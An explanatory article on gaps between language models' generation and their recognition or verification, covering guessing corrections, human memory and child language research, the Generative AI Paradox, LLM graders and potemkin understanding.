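# Gaps between what AI models can recognize and what they can produce

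## How recognition and production are tested

A language model can fail to give an answer when asked for it but still pick that answer out of a list. The reverse also happens, when a model writes a good answer and then misjudges it in a later question. Researchers treat both mismatches as gaps between production and recognition. Production, which most people who work on language models call generation, means giving an answer with no candidates shown. Recognition means judging or choosing among answers given in the question. It covers selection, where the model picks the right answer from a list, and verification, where the model says whether one proposed answer is correct.

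People ask chatbots for facts and also ask them whether facts they already have are right. Developers also have models check their own answers to improve them, which helps only if the models are better at checking than at answering. Finding out whether they are requires comparing scores from different kinds of test, and much of the difficulty comes from that comparison.

### One fact, four questions

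Take the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A tester can put it to a model in at least four test formats:

- Free response: "What is the capital of Australia?"
- Selection, usually as multiple choice: "Which of these is the capital of Australia: Adelaide, Canberra, Hobart or Perth?"
- Verification, usually as a yes/no question: "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?"
- Probability scoring: the tester asks nothing, but reads off how probable the model makes "Canberra" as the continuation of "The capital of Australia is", and compares that with the figures for other cities.

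The way a language model generates text helps explain why it might pass some of these tests and fail others. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If an answer has four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the model produces it about 66% of the time.

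Suppose a small, poorly trained model is given "The capital of Australia is" and assigns a probability of 0.45 to Sydney, 0.30 to Canberra, 0.05 to Perth, and less to Adelaide and Hobart. For simplicity, each name is one token. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model answers "Sydney" and fails the free-response question every time. If the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the model answers correctly in 30% of attempts. Under probability scoring, the model passes if the other candidates are Adelaide, Hobart and Perth, because Canberra is more probable than any of them, but it fails if Sydney is also a candidate.

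The other two formats require separate computations because the model's input is different. When the prompt lists several cities, a weak association between Canberra and government may be enough for the model to choose correctly. If asked whether Canberra is the capital, the model may well say yes. But it may also say yes to Sydney, and asking only about Canberra would not reveal this.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models partway through training on invented facts could verify them well above chance, while their production was near zero. They attribute this partly to differences between the two operations. Verification is typically one decision between a few tokens, such as "True" and "False", while production requires sampling a sequence from the whole vocabulary, with each step adding to the difficulty. They also cite a result from statistical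 learning theory that it is generally easier to learn a boundary between right and wrong cases than the full distribution the cases come from.

The argument from token counts fits short, direct answers best. In their own experiments, Davidson and colleagues had the models reason before answering, so even a yes or no came at the end of a longer sampled text. Compounding also cannot explain a failure when the right answer is a single token, where the only difficulty is that every other token, including Sydney, competes with it.

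### Correcting for guessing

Scores on different question formats can't be compared directly, because random guessing gets more questions right in some formats than in others. A program that guessed at random would get 25% on four-option multiple choice, 50% on yes/no questions and almost nothing on free-response questions. Suppose a model gets 55% on free-response questions, 70% on multiple choice and 78% on yes/no questions, half of which have "yes" as the right answer. These scores don't by themselves show that the model recognizes far more than it can produce.

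The usual remedy is the correction for guessing, which rescales a score so that chance is 0 and perfect is 1:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Test format | Raw accuracy | Chance | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free response | 55% | about 0% | 0.55 |
| Four-option selection | 70% | 25% | 0.60 |
| Balanced yes/no verification | 78% | 50% | 0.56 |

The spread in scores has shrunk from 23 points to 5. Verification, which had the highest raw score, is now one point above production, a difference that would mean very little on a test of ordinary size.

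The method comes from school examinations. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) traces it to early complaints that multiple-choice scores were too high, since the same students did worse on short-answer tests. Frary's version divides the number of wrong answers by one less than the number of options, then subtracts the result from the number of right answers. On 100 questions, that gives 70 − 30/3 = 60 for the multiple-choice score above and 78 − 22/1 = 56 for the yes/no score. When every question is answered, this is the same correction in different notation.

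The standard correction for guessing assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly among all the options. On a test of 100 four-option questions, someone who knows 60 answers and guesses the other 40 will get about 10 of those right by luck, and so score 70. The correction subtracts a third of a point for each of the 30 wrong answers, which brings the score back to 60. Frary calls this view of guessing "simplistic". In one of his examples, a student knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the remaining three, the student gets 5 right and 10 wrong on average. The corrected score is 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points, although the correction is meant to give zero to a student who knows none of the answers.

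Wrong answers offered beside the right one are called distractors, and the example extends to any number of weak ones. If the student can rule out two of the three distractors, half the guesses succeed and the corrected score is 0.33. If all three are absurd, the corrected score is 1.00, even though the student could not have named a single answer unaided. The score can also be negative: our imaginary model, offered Sydney every time and choosing it every time, scores 0% raw and −0.33 corrected. A tester can put the same model almost anywhere between these extremes by mixing easy and hard distractors. Davidson and colleagues illustrate the difference in difficulty with the capital of France, for which "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London".

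Another weakness of yes/no tests is that scores depend on the share of questions whose right answer is yes. A model that accepts everything scores 90% if 90% of the proposals are true. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score a model would get by always giving the more common verdict. Their measure is accuracy − max(α, 1 − α), where α is the share of false proposals. If one proposal in ten is false, a verifier needs more than 90% accuracy to score above zero. With an even split, the 78% above becomes 0.28 out of a possible 0.50, and dividing by 0.50 gives the 0.56 in the table.

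The correction is worth making, but it removes only the advantage of blind luck. It doesn't change the ranking of models that all took the same test and answered every question, because it applies the same linear formula to every score. It also cannot turn a multiple-choice score into an estimate of a free-response score, a use that Frary warns against. In his example, a student who correctly spells 85 of 100 dictated words, drawn at random from a list of 1,000, can probably spell about 850 words on the list. If the test were multiple choice, scores would rise, partly through lucky guesses and partly because people recognize spellings they could not have written. Frary sees no theoretical basis for predicting the size of either effect, so both have to be measured by experiment.

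Free response avoids most of the guessing problem but requires a judgment about which wordings count as correct. Davidson and colleagues used another language model to make this judgment by comparing each output with the correct answer.

### Recall and recognition in people

Much of the debate about models borrows from research on human memory, where psychologists distinguish recall (remembering a name) from recognition (picking it from a list). Davidson and colleagues draw this parallel explicitly and cite theories that recall and recognition rely on related but partly distinct mechanisms. People usually score higher on recognition tests.

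Recognition is usually easier than recall, but psychologists can reverse this. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had 16 people learn 48 pairs of words until they had gone through the list perfectly twice. He then tested whether they could recognize the second word of each pair. They failed to recognize about 10% of the words they had learned. He argued that access to a memory depends on the cue, and that a recall test can provide better cues than a recognition test. Here, the first word of a pair could bring back the second more reliably than seeing the second word alone.

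Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, examined when people fail to recognize words they can recall. Twenty-four people first tried to recognize famous surnames and then tried to recall them from cues. They often failed to recognize common names, such as Cooper, that they later recalled. With names like Kierkegaard, which point to one person, this happened for only 1.4% of the names they could recall. A plausible explanation is that "Cooper" alone leaves it unclear which Cooper is meant, while a good cue makes it clear. A language model's cue is its prompt, and the four questions about Canberra are four different cues. If the human parallel holds at all, formats that contain the answer may not always be easier.

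The other common comparison is with children, who understand words long before they say them. *Moderating Effects of Early Pointing on Developmental Trajectories of Word Comprehension* followed 77 infants using a standard vocabulary checklist. At 15 months they understood about 51% of the listed words and said about 6%. At 18 months they understood 61% and said 17%. They said about 48% at 24 months, roughly the share they had understood at 15 months. According to Clark, in *First Language Vocabulary Acquisition*, people continue to understand more words than they use throughout their lives.

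### Where children produce first

Grammar does not always follow the same pattern as vocabulary, because children can use some pronouns correctly before they reliably understand them. In "Bert washed him", *him* cannot mean Bert. *Pronouns in competition* (Hendriks, Siekman and colleagues, 2007) describes how English-speaking children accept that reading about half the time until the age of six or seven. The same children understand *himself* correctly from early on, and they use both words as adults do when they speak.

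Hendriks and colleagues favor the explanation that listening requires an extra step here. To rule out Bert, a listener has to realize that a speaker who meant Bert would have said "himself". A speaker already knows who washed whom and only has to choose the word.

In *Children's Pronoun Interpretation Problems Are Related to Theory of Mind and Inhibition*, Kuijper, Hartman and Hendriks (2021) tested both comprehension and production in Dutch children aged 6 to 12. In the comprehension test, a child saw a picture of, for example, an elephant and an alligator, heard "The elephant is hitting him", and pressed a key to say whether the sentence matched the picture. The 38 typically developing children were correct 98% of the time when it matched and 87% of the time when it did not. They made almost no errors when the sentence used *himself*. They also made almost no errors in the production test,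 where they described similar pictures.

This is a verification test, so the lessons about scoring apply. Averaging 98% and 87% and correcting for chance gives 0.85, which is still below the near-perfect production score. The children made most of their errors on items where the right answer was no, which Kuijper and colleagues think is probably due to a bias towards yes. The production result also needs careful interpretation, because the test contains few correct pronouns to count. When one animal acted on another, the children used a full noun ("the elephant is hitting the crocodile") 95% of the time, as Dutch adults do. The test does show that children hardly ever said *him* when they should have said *himself*. They did so 4 times in 769 sentences, counting also the children with autism or ADHD whom the researchers tested.

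Children who did worse at working out what one person thinks another person believes also made more pronoun errors, as the extra-step account predicts. So did children with weaker impulse control. Neither link remained statistically significant once the analysis included age, so both may partly reflect general development.

The gap is larger for word order. *Production before comprehension in the emergence of transitive constructions* (Cannizzaro and Hendriks, 2020) tested Dutch toddlers on sentences like "The car is pushing the cow". When the children heard a sentence and pointed to one of two pictures, two-year-olds chose correctly 54% of the time and three-year-olds 70%. When they described such scenes, they put subject and object in the right order 81% and 92% of the time. Both scores need correcting for chance, because a child who pointed at random or put the two nouns in random order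 would be right half the time. On a corrected scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the three-year-olds score 0.40 for comprehension and 0.84 for production, and the two-year-olds score 0.08 and 0.62. The two-year-olds' production score comes from only five children, because the other ten said too little to be scored.

Some critics attribute the whole pattern to the tests. Earlier experiments made toddlers act out sentences with toys, which is demanding, and a correct sentence from a two-year-old may be a phrase learned by heart. Cannizzaro and Hendriks tested the first objection by also tracking where children looked when no response was required. The children's gaze showed no better understanding than their pointing had. Their understanding did depend on the type of sentence, however. Three-year-olds understood 79% of sentences in which an animal acted on an object and 54% of those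 in which an object acted on an animal, while their own sentences were right 96% and 92% of the time. They seem to have weighed word order against an expectation that the living thing is the one acting.

The objection has more support in the case of pronouns. *Preschoolers’ comprehension of pronouns and reflexives* reports eye-tracking evidence that Dutch three- and four-year-olds are beginning to understand pronouns, and argues that tasks requiring a response may be too demanding for children that young. *Coloring Book*, a paper on a new way of testing comprehension, cites other researchers who hold that test methods cause or enlarge the pronoun delay.

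Some researchers argue that language models produce more than they understand. Models can write expert-looking answers and then fail simpler questions about them, whereas people normally understand a subject before they can produce expert work in it. Others argue that models recognize more than they can produce, as Davidson and colleagues do for facts. Still others think that much of the difference, in either direction, comes from how the question is asked.

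## The case that models produce more than they understand

The best-known argument that models produce more than they understand comes from *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023. At that time, the language model GPT-4 and the image generator Midjourney could produce in seconds work that would challenge a trained professional. The researchers were puzzled that such systems also made basic mistakes that few untrained people would make.

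West and colleagues argue that models learn to produce expert-looking work because developers train them directly to reproduce it. This ability doesn't depend on understanding the work, so it can exceed the models' understanding. In people, basic understanding nearly always comes before expert production. The paper's subtitle, "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand", reverses the physicist Richard Feynman's remark "What I cannot create, I do not understand", which the paper quotes at the start.

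### A claim about models and people

West and colleagues state the hypothesis as a formula. For a task t, let g be a score for producing answers and u a score for understanding them:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

In words, if a person and the model produced answers equally well, the person would understand those answers better, by more than a margin ε. The paper requires ε to be "reasonably large" but doesn't give it a value.

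The formula compares a model with a person, not the model's production score with its own recognition score. Suppose a model writes an acceptable summary 70% of the time and picks the right summary from a list 80% of the time. The hypothesis still holds if people who write acceptable summaries equally often pick the right one 95% of the time. It fails for a model that writes acceptable summaries 90% of the time and picks the right one 75% of the time, if people who write that well pick no better.

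Testers can rarely find people and models with equal production scores, so West and colleagues count a task as support when the model matches or beats people at production but does worse than they do at recognition. This assumes that people good enough to match the model at production would be even better at recognition. Their data provide some indirect evidence for this assumption, which is about differences between people. Across tasks, people tended to select better answers where they also produced better ones, and this relationship was steeper for people than for GPT-4.

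Nouha Dziri, one of the team, told the journalist Ananya in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* that for people, understanding is a prerequisite for generating correct text. Her claim is broader than the paper's, which is about expert-level work. The Dutch toddlers who put subject and object in the right order before they could reliably follow such sentences are a counterexample to her claim, but they don't contradict the paper.

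### Selecting the right answer

West and colleagues measured understanding with a selection test, which they call selective evaluation, and with interrogative evaluation, in which a model answers questions about a model-generated text or image.

The selective test used 13 language datasets, with tasks such as continuing a conversation, answering questions about a passage, summarizing an article, explaining everyday events and drawing inferences. West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 500 examples from each dataset, and crowdworkers judged whether the models' written answers were acceptable. Crowdworkers also took the selection test. To measure human production, the researchers had workers judge the datasets' reference answers, which people had written.

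On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at production and lost to them at selection, and on 7 of those, both models did. When workers compared answers side by side, they often preferred GPT-4's answers, typically because they were longer, more elegant or more informative than the human ones.

Several features of the design favored this result. Different people wrote the reference answers and took the selection test, so no one's production and selection were compared directly. Reference answers can also be very terse. In a sample form in the paper, a man goes to a bar after a rough day at work, and the question is why he went. One answer explains at length that he wanted to relax and forget his troubles, and the other is "Settle down". Scoring also differed, since any acceptable answer counted in production but only one candidate counted in selection.

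The human selection scores had another advantage, because each answer was the majority vote of three workers from a pool of 130 who had done best in a qualifying round. If each worker is right 90% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 97% of the time. The paper describes no such vote for the models, whose answers were sampled with some randomness. This difference alone could produce a gap of a few points.

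It could not explain the results when West and colleagues made the distractors harder. On XSUM, a dataset of articles and short summaries, GPT-4 chose the correct summary 100% of the time when the distractors were summaries of other articles. To make harder distractors, the researchers replaced up to two names or other entities in an article with others from the same article, then had GPT-4 summarize the altered version. This produced plausible summaries with a wrong detail. With these distractors, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 19%, while people's stayed high.

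Unless each list had more than five candidates, 19% is worse than random guessing, so something about the wrong summaries made GPT-4 favor them. It was possibly their style, since GPT-4 had written them and a person had written the right answer. The workers still chose the accurate summary, so GPT-4 did fail to check a text against its source. But that is a narrower failure than not understanding the article, and its size depends on distractors that came from the model under test. GPT-4's score fell much less on the other dataset with hard distractors, a set of conversations based on documents. West and colleagues found that models made most of their mistakes when the candidates were long and difficult.

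### Answering questions about their own texts

In the interrogative test for language, a model wrote a text and then answered multiple-choice questions about it, with the text still available. On XSUM, for example, it received a summary, wrote an article to fit it, and then picked the summary that best matched the article. On a dialogue dataset, it wrote a conversation leading up to a given line and then picked the line that came next. West and colleagues used only texts that people had judged correct.

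GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often chose the wrong answer, and people who read the same texts did better. This is a fair comparison of readers, but the hypothesis is about people who can also write such texts. West and colleagues assumed that these people would answer questions about their own texts almost perfectly, but did not test this. The assumption is plausible for someone who has their own text in front of them, but the size of the gap depends on it.

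They also questioned GPT-4 about details in three of its own stories, using questions they wrote by hand. Some of the mistakes they report are debatable. In one story, three friends spend years "sketching designs" before deciding to build a house, and then one of them, Bob, sketches a two-story design. Asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 said once. The researchers marked this wrong because of the earlier years of sketching, though a reader might well take the question to be about the house they built. In another story, a character "constantly discouraged their dangerous adventures", and GPT-4 said that she had initially discouraged the treasure hunt. The researchers marked this wrong because the story doesn't say so explicitly. No one gave these questions to people, so it's hard to know how many would have given the same answers.

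A further experiment in the appendix gave the opposite pattern. GPT-4 had to write text that met strict constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the last, and then answer questions about whether it had met them. It was often better at checking the constraints than at meeting them. This rules out the simpler idea that models always produce better than they recognize, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, because people might be even better at checking such constraints, a task West and colleagues call trivial for humans.

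### Images made by one system and judged by another

In 2023 the best systems for making images were usually separate from the best systems for interpreting them, so the image tests used both kinds. Midjourney made pictures from written prompts. CLIP and OpenCLIP, which score how well a picture matches a caption, were then tested on choosing between a right and a wrong picture. The prompts came from four collections, ranging from captions of ordinary photographs (COCO) to deliberately difficult scenes (DrawBench).

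| Prompts | Midjourney: production | CLIP: selection | OpenCLIP: selection | People: selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85.0% | 85.6% | 81.7% | 92.9% |
| PaintSkill | 80.4% | 82.0% | 85.3% | 99.3% |
| T2ICompBench | 71.2% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| DrawBench | 62.6% | 78.6% | 84.5% | 100% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the raw score is higher for selection than for production. But the models choose between only two pictures, and correcting for guessing lowers CLIP's scores to between 0.57 and 0.71, below Midjourney's on every set of prompts. OpenCLIP's corrected scores range from 0.63 to 0.71 and are higher than Midjourney's only on DrawBench. The comparison favors Midjourney, though, because it makes four pictures for each prompt and West and colleagues scored it by the prompt, on the grounds that users pick the best of the four.

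The important result for the hypothesis is that people beat both systems on all four sets. West and colleagues did not ask people to produce images, and assumed that the average person could not match Midjourney. That is surely right about how polished the images look, but drawing by hand is limited by skills that have nothing to do with understanding a scene. The larger problem is that Midjourney produced the images while CLIP did the recognition, and it is not paradoxical for one system to be better at producing images than another is at recognizing them. Researchers can now test the hypothesis more directly with single models that both make and interpret images.

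The image results also show how much the distractors matter, because each selection score averages an easy half and a hard half. When the wrong picture came from a different prompt, people scored 100%, and so did the systems, with few exceptions. When Midjourney had made both pictures from the same prompt and one contained a subtle mistake, OpenCLIP scored between 63% and 71%, and people scored between 86% and 100%. The gap was about zero with easy distractors and 22 to 31 points with hard ones. West and colleagues kept only pictures on which three workers agreed, which removed many cases that might have confused people.

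In the interrogative version, systems answered 1,871 questions about Midjourney's pictures, such as whether an object was present or where it was. People were right 96% to 98% of the time, depending on the set of prompts. The best version of BLIP-2, a model for answering questions about images, scored 85% to 91%. Counting only the questions they agreed to answer, Microsoft's BingChat scored 80% to 87% and Google's Bard 56% to 74%. The chatbots were more advanced than BLIP-2 but did worse, which does not fit the theory well. Midjourney satisfied between 52% and 84% of the prompts, less than BLIP-2's score on each set, though a picture has to get a whole prompt right and a question covers only one detail.

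### Why production might run ahead

West and colleagues offer several explanations but test none of them. The main one is the training objective. A generative model is trained to reproduce its training data, and understanding helps only insofar as it improves the reproduction. They add that a language model imitates a medium with many authors rather than one person, so it may put more weight on what is typical of a kind of document than on the details that make a particular document consistent. That would fit GPT-4's tendency to favor summaries that looked right but had a name wrong.

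Another explanation is that models train on far more text than a person could read. They estimate that an average reader would need more than 32 years just to read Wikipedia. A model that has seen many solutions to a problem can reuse one, while a person who has not seen them has to reason one out. They also suggest that developers may have favored designs that are good at production because it is harder for people and therefore economically more valuable.

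These accounts fit the language results better than the image results. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with captions, a task very close to the selection test, so a training objective that rewards production can't explain its poor choices. Memorized text is also a weaker explanation for errors in the interrogative test, where the model has just written the passage and can still read it.

### Models that know the answer and misgrade it

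If production outruns understanding, a model that can answer a question may still be a poor judge of other answers to it. This matters because developers often use strong models to grade weaker ones. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh et al., 2024) tested this on 905 trivia questions in December 2023. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2 and a smaller open model, Vicuna-13b, answered the questions, and three of the researchers marked every answer by hand. The three larger models then graded answers without seeing the correct one, each using a marking guide it had written.

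The table gives the share of verdicts that agreed with the human marking. The top row is the approximate score of a grader that always gives the more common verdict. The score is approximate because Oh and colleagues left out answers that a grader marked "I don't know" or still called partially correct after a second look.

| Grader (own accuracy on the questions) | GPT-3.5's answers | GPT-4's answers | PaLM-2's answers | Vicuna's answers |
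|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common verdict | 79% | 88% | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 (79%) | – | 78% | 77% | 33% |
| GPT-4 (88%) | 88% | – | 87% | 64% |
| PaLM-2 (66%) | 79% | 79% | – | 52% |

On average, GPT-3.5 graded 62% of answers correctly and GPT-4 80%, both lower than their accuracy at answering. PaLM-2 averaged 70%, slightly higher than its accuracy at answering. As Oh and colleagues point out, most of the drop comes from grading Vicuna's answers, and some of that is due to differences in marking rules. Vicuna often added new quiz questions after its answer, or listed several options without choosing one. The researchers counted a right answer as right even if irrelevant text followed it, but GPT-4's own guide classed answers with irrelevant details as partially correct.

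The top row shows that GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 would both have done better on GPT-4's answers by accepting every one. So it is misleading that, without Vicuna, the grading scores look close to the answering scores. Only GPT-4 clearly did better on all three sets it graded than it would have by giving every answer the same verdict.

The most direct evidence comes from models grading answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. Oh and colleagues report grading accuracies of 80% to 90% on these questions, where one might expect 100%, though adding up their published counts gives 77% to 79%. By those counts, two of the three models failed to reject most wrong answers. PaLM-2 accepted 91% of right answers but rejected only 16% of wrong ones, and GPT-3.5 accepted 86% and rejected 32%. GPT-4 did about equally well on both, accepting about 79% of right answers and rejecting about 80% of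 wrong ones. GPT-4 also failed to accept about 7.7% of its own answers, GPT-3.5 18% and PaLM-2 4%.

Oh and colleagues also looked at questions that a grader had got wrong and another model had got right. The graders accepted 73% to 89% of those right answers. The researchers take this as a sign that grading doesn't reflect what a model knows, but it could instead mean that a model recognized an answer it had failed to produce. PaLM-2's result can be explained by a tendency to accept most answers, since it accepted 84% of wrong answers even on questions it had solved.

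The study tests the claim that a model's recognition is worse than its own production. This is stronger than the hypothesis of West and colleagues, which the study doesn't test because it included no human graders. The stronger claim seems to be true for GPT-3.5 on these questions, but for GPT-4 the drop was small once the answers were well formed.

### Newer models

These scores all come from 2023 systems, and later studies give a more mixed picture. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge answers by three generally weaker models on 21 tasks. The judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. Lin and colleagues did not find the general drop from answering to judging that earlier research had reported. However, they scored judging with F1, which here rewards accepting right answers and gives no direct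 credit for rejecting wrong ones. If 80% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything has an F1 score of 0.89.

The judges still erred mainly by accepting too many answers. On average, the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct, depending on the judge. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 rejected only about 60% of wrong answers to questions they had solved themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better on these.

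Lin and colleagues then asked whether a judge does better on the particular questions it can solve. Their partial correlations measure how closely solving and judging go together after removing the influence of whether the judged answer was right. Zero means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Of the 33 correlations they report, one for each combination of judge and dataset, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. Some of these figures are hard to interpret because the best judges solved nearly every question in the grade-school math dataset, which left few failures to compare.

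Their proposed remedy was to show each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, which raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, however, this improved the judging only for judges whose own accuracy was above 50%, since a wrong reference can mislead. Still, the judges evidently hadn't been making full use of answers they could produce.

These weak correlations are across questions within one model. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) instead compares models with one another, and reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between accuracy at a task and accuracy at judging it, on tests of math, general knowledge and programming. Stronger models tend to be better at both. A developer can therefore expect a better answerer to be a better judge overall, but can't rely on it to judge answers well on the specific questions it can answer.

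*Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) presents a newer version of the interrogative test. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and two other models explained concepts, wrote multiple-choice questions from their explanations, and then answered the questions without seeing the explanations. The models did worse on these questions than on existing MMLU-Pro questions, which the researchers interpret as a gap between explaining concepts and comprehending them. That conclusion is shaky because the models also wrote the answer keys, so a low score may reflect a bad key, and because the study did not score the explanations. The models tended to choose the same option when a question was reworded, which suggests that many of the errors were stable disagreements with the key rather than random slips. Answering the related question of whether models can apply concepts they define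 correctly requires independent answer keys.

Other recent work casts doubt on whether models excel at production, at least in longer texts. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested whether models notice plot holes, such as a war wound that moves from Watson's arm to his knee. Most models struggled with stories averaging about 730 words, and almost all were close to chance on longer ones. But the best detector found over 50% more plot holes in model-written summaries than in the human originals, and over 100% more in model-written modern adaptations. Li, Guo and colleagues, in *Lost in Stories*, also report that models can contradict their own established facts when writing long stories. In these cases, models seem weak both at recognizing inconsistencies and at avoiding them in their own writing.

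Newer models have also caught up with people on some tests of understanding. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) revisits an earlier claim that models understand simple English statements less well than people do. A newer OpenAI model, o1-mini, made no errors. People and the weaker models had particular trouble with actions that can be mutual, such as kissing.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) compared production and recognition in two generations of models, with a human baseline of 3,824 people. People and models wrote answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Judges then saw one human and one AI answer to the same story and were asked to pick out either the human one or the AI one. The researchers scored the judges using d′, which is 0 at chance, positive above chance and negative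 when a judge systematically picks the wrong answer.

| Judge and AI answers | Find the AI answer (d′) | Find the human answer (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4's answers | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4, GPT-4's answers | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People, GPT-5's answers | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5's answers | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4 did worse than people at both tasks. It tended to pick the longer answer in both, which worked for finding AI answers but not human ones. People found GPT-5's answers harder than GPT-4's to distinguish from human ones, and GPT-5 was also much better than people at telling AI and human answers apart. Production and recognition therefore improved together on this task.

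This unusual task measures how human an answer looks rather than whether it is right, and GPT-5 may have had an advantage in spotting its own style. Zhao and colleagues did find that people remained comparatively better at explaining their choices. They asked judges to explain each choice and compared the explanations with the features that actually predicted the judges' choices, such as typing errors and punctuation. GPT-5's explanations matched those features only partly, and people's matched better.

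## Models that define a concept correctly and misapply it

A language model can define a concept correctly and still get simple examples of it wrong. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages. In their opening example, GPT-4o explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to fill in the last word of the third line in a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out", and it chose "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they do not.

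The other two lines ended in "frost" and "lost", so GPT-4o may have matched the wrong pair. But Mancoridis and colleagues call the combination of answers "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". Their claim is about which misunderstandings are possible for models and for people, whereas West and colleagues had compared how well each understands things.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

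Mancoridis and colleagues start their argument from human exams. A teacher can't check whether a student would classify every possible poem correctly, so she asks a few questions and infers the rest. They think this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, systematic ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way each time.

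They formalize the idea as follows. Let X be all the texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns each text in X a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it is not. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might actually hold, including the mistaken ones. A keystone set S is then a minimal set of texts for which

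if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

In other words, a person who is right about everything in S must be right about the whole concept.

Suppose people held only three interpretations of "haiku": three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, three lines of 5, 8 and 5, and any poem with three lines. A 5-8-5 poem would then be a keystone, because only people with the correct 5-7-5 interpretation would reject it. But a model might reject that poem and accept one with lines of 5, 7 and 6 syllables. No person in this example would give both answers, so the keystone doesn't detect the model's mistake. The model has potemkin understanding, and Mancoridis and colleagues call the 5-7-6 poem a potemkin.

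Let F_l be the set of interpretations that models might hold. Keystones are valid tests of models when F_l = F_h or, more generally, when F_l is a subset of F_h. Otherwise, a model can pass an exam designed for people without understanding the subject. Its score still predicts how it will do on similar questions, but doesn't support conclusions about how it will use the same concepts in other ways, which is usually what people want to learn from the score.

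Keyon Vafa, one of the researchers, gave an example of such a failure in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). He and other colleagues had trained a model on street directions in Manhattan, and 99% of its routes were accurate. When they tried to reconstruct the model's map from those routes, they found invented roads and diagonals across the rectangular grid. We would expect a person who gave such accurate directions to have a better map in mind.

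The argument therefore depends on the factual claims that models make mistakes outside the human set and that people who pass the chosen keystone understand the concept. The experiments test only the claim about models.

### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as initial evidence that a model understood a concept. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers graded the definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct.

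The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- Classification: say whether an example is an instance of the concept. This is a verification test.
- Generation: produce an instance that meets extra conditions, such as an example of a literary technique that is about friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- Editing: change or complete an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one.

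The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. Overall it was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. For classification, Mancoridis and colleagues corrected for guessing by doubling the error rate, so that 1 corresponds to chance. The rate of 0.55 therefore means that models got about 27% of the classification questions wrong.

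*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests that this doubling looks like a way to inflate the numbers, and halves all three columns to undo it. Halving is right for classification but wrong for generation and editing, where the published rates are plain error rates. The game theory results in the appendix show this. Each model generated one example for each of the nine concepts, and GPT-4o's potemkin rate was 0.78, or seven wrong out of nine. Halving it would give three and a half wrong answers. Gemini's rate was 1.00 with a standard error of zero, which makes sense only if all nine answers were wrong. So the models failed about 40% of the generation and editing tasks, not the 20% given in the critique.

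The overall classification rate of 0.44 in the conference version's main table is a misprint. The appendix gives 0.55, and no model in the main table has a rate below 0.47.

The models were better at recognizing instances in some subjects and better at producing them in others. The three subject rows below are simple averages of the seven models' published rates, and lower is better.

| Potemkin rate | Classification (scaled) | Generation | Editing |
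|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Game theory | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Overall, as published | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

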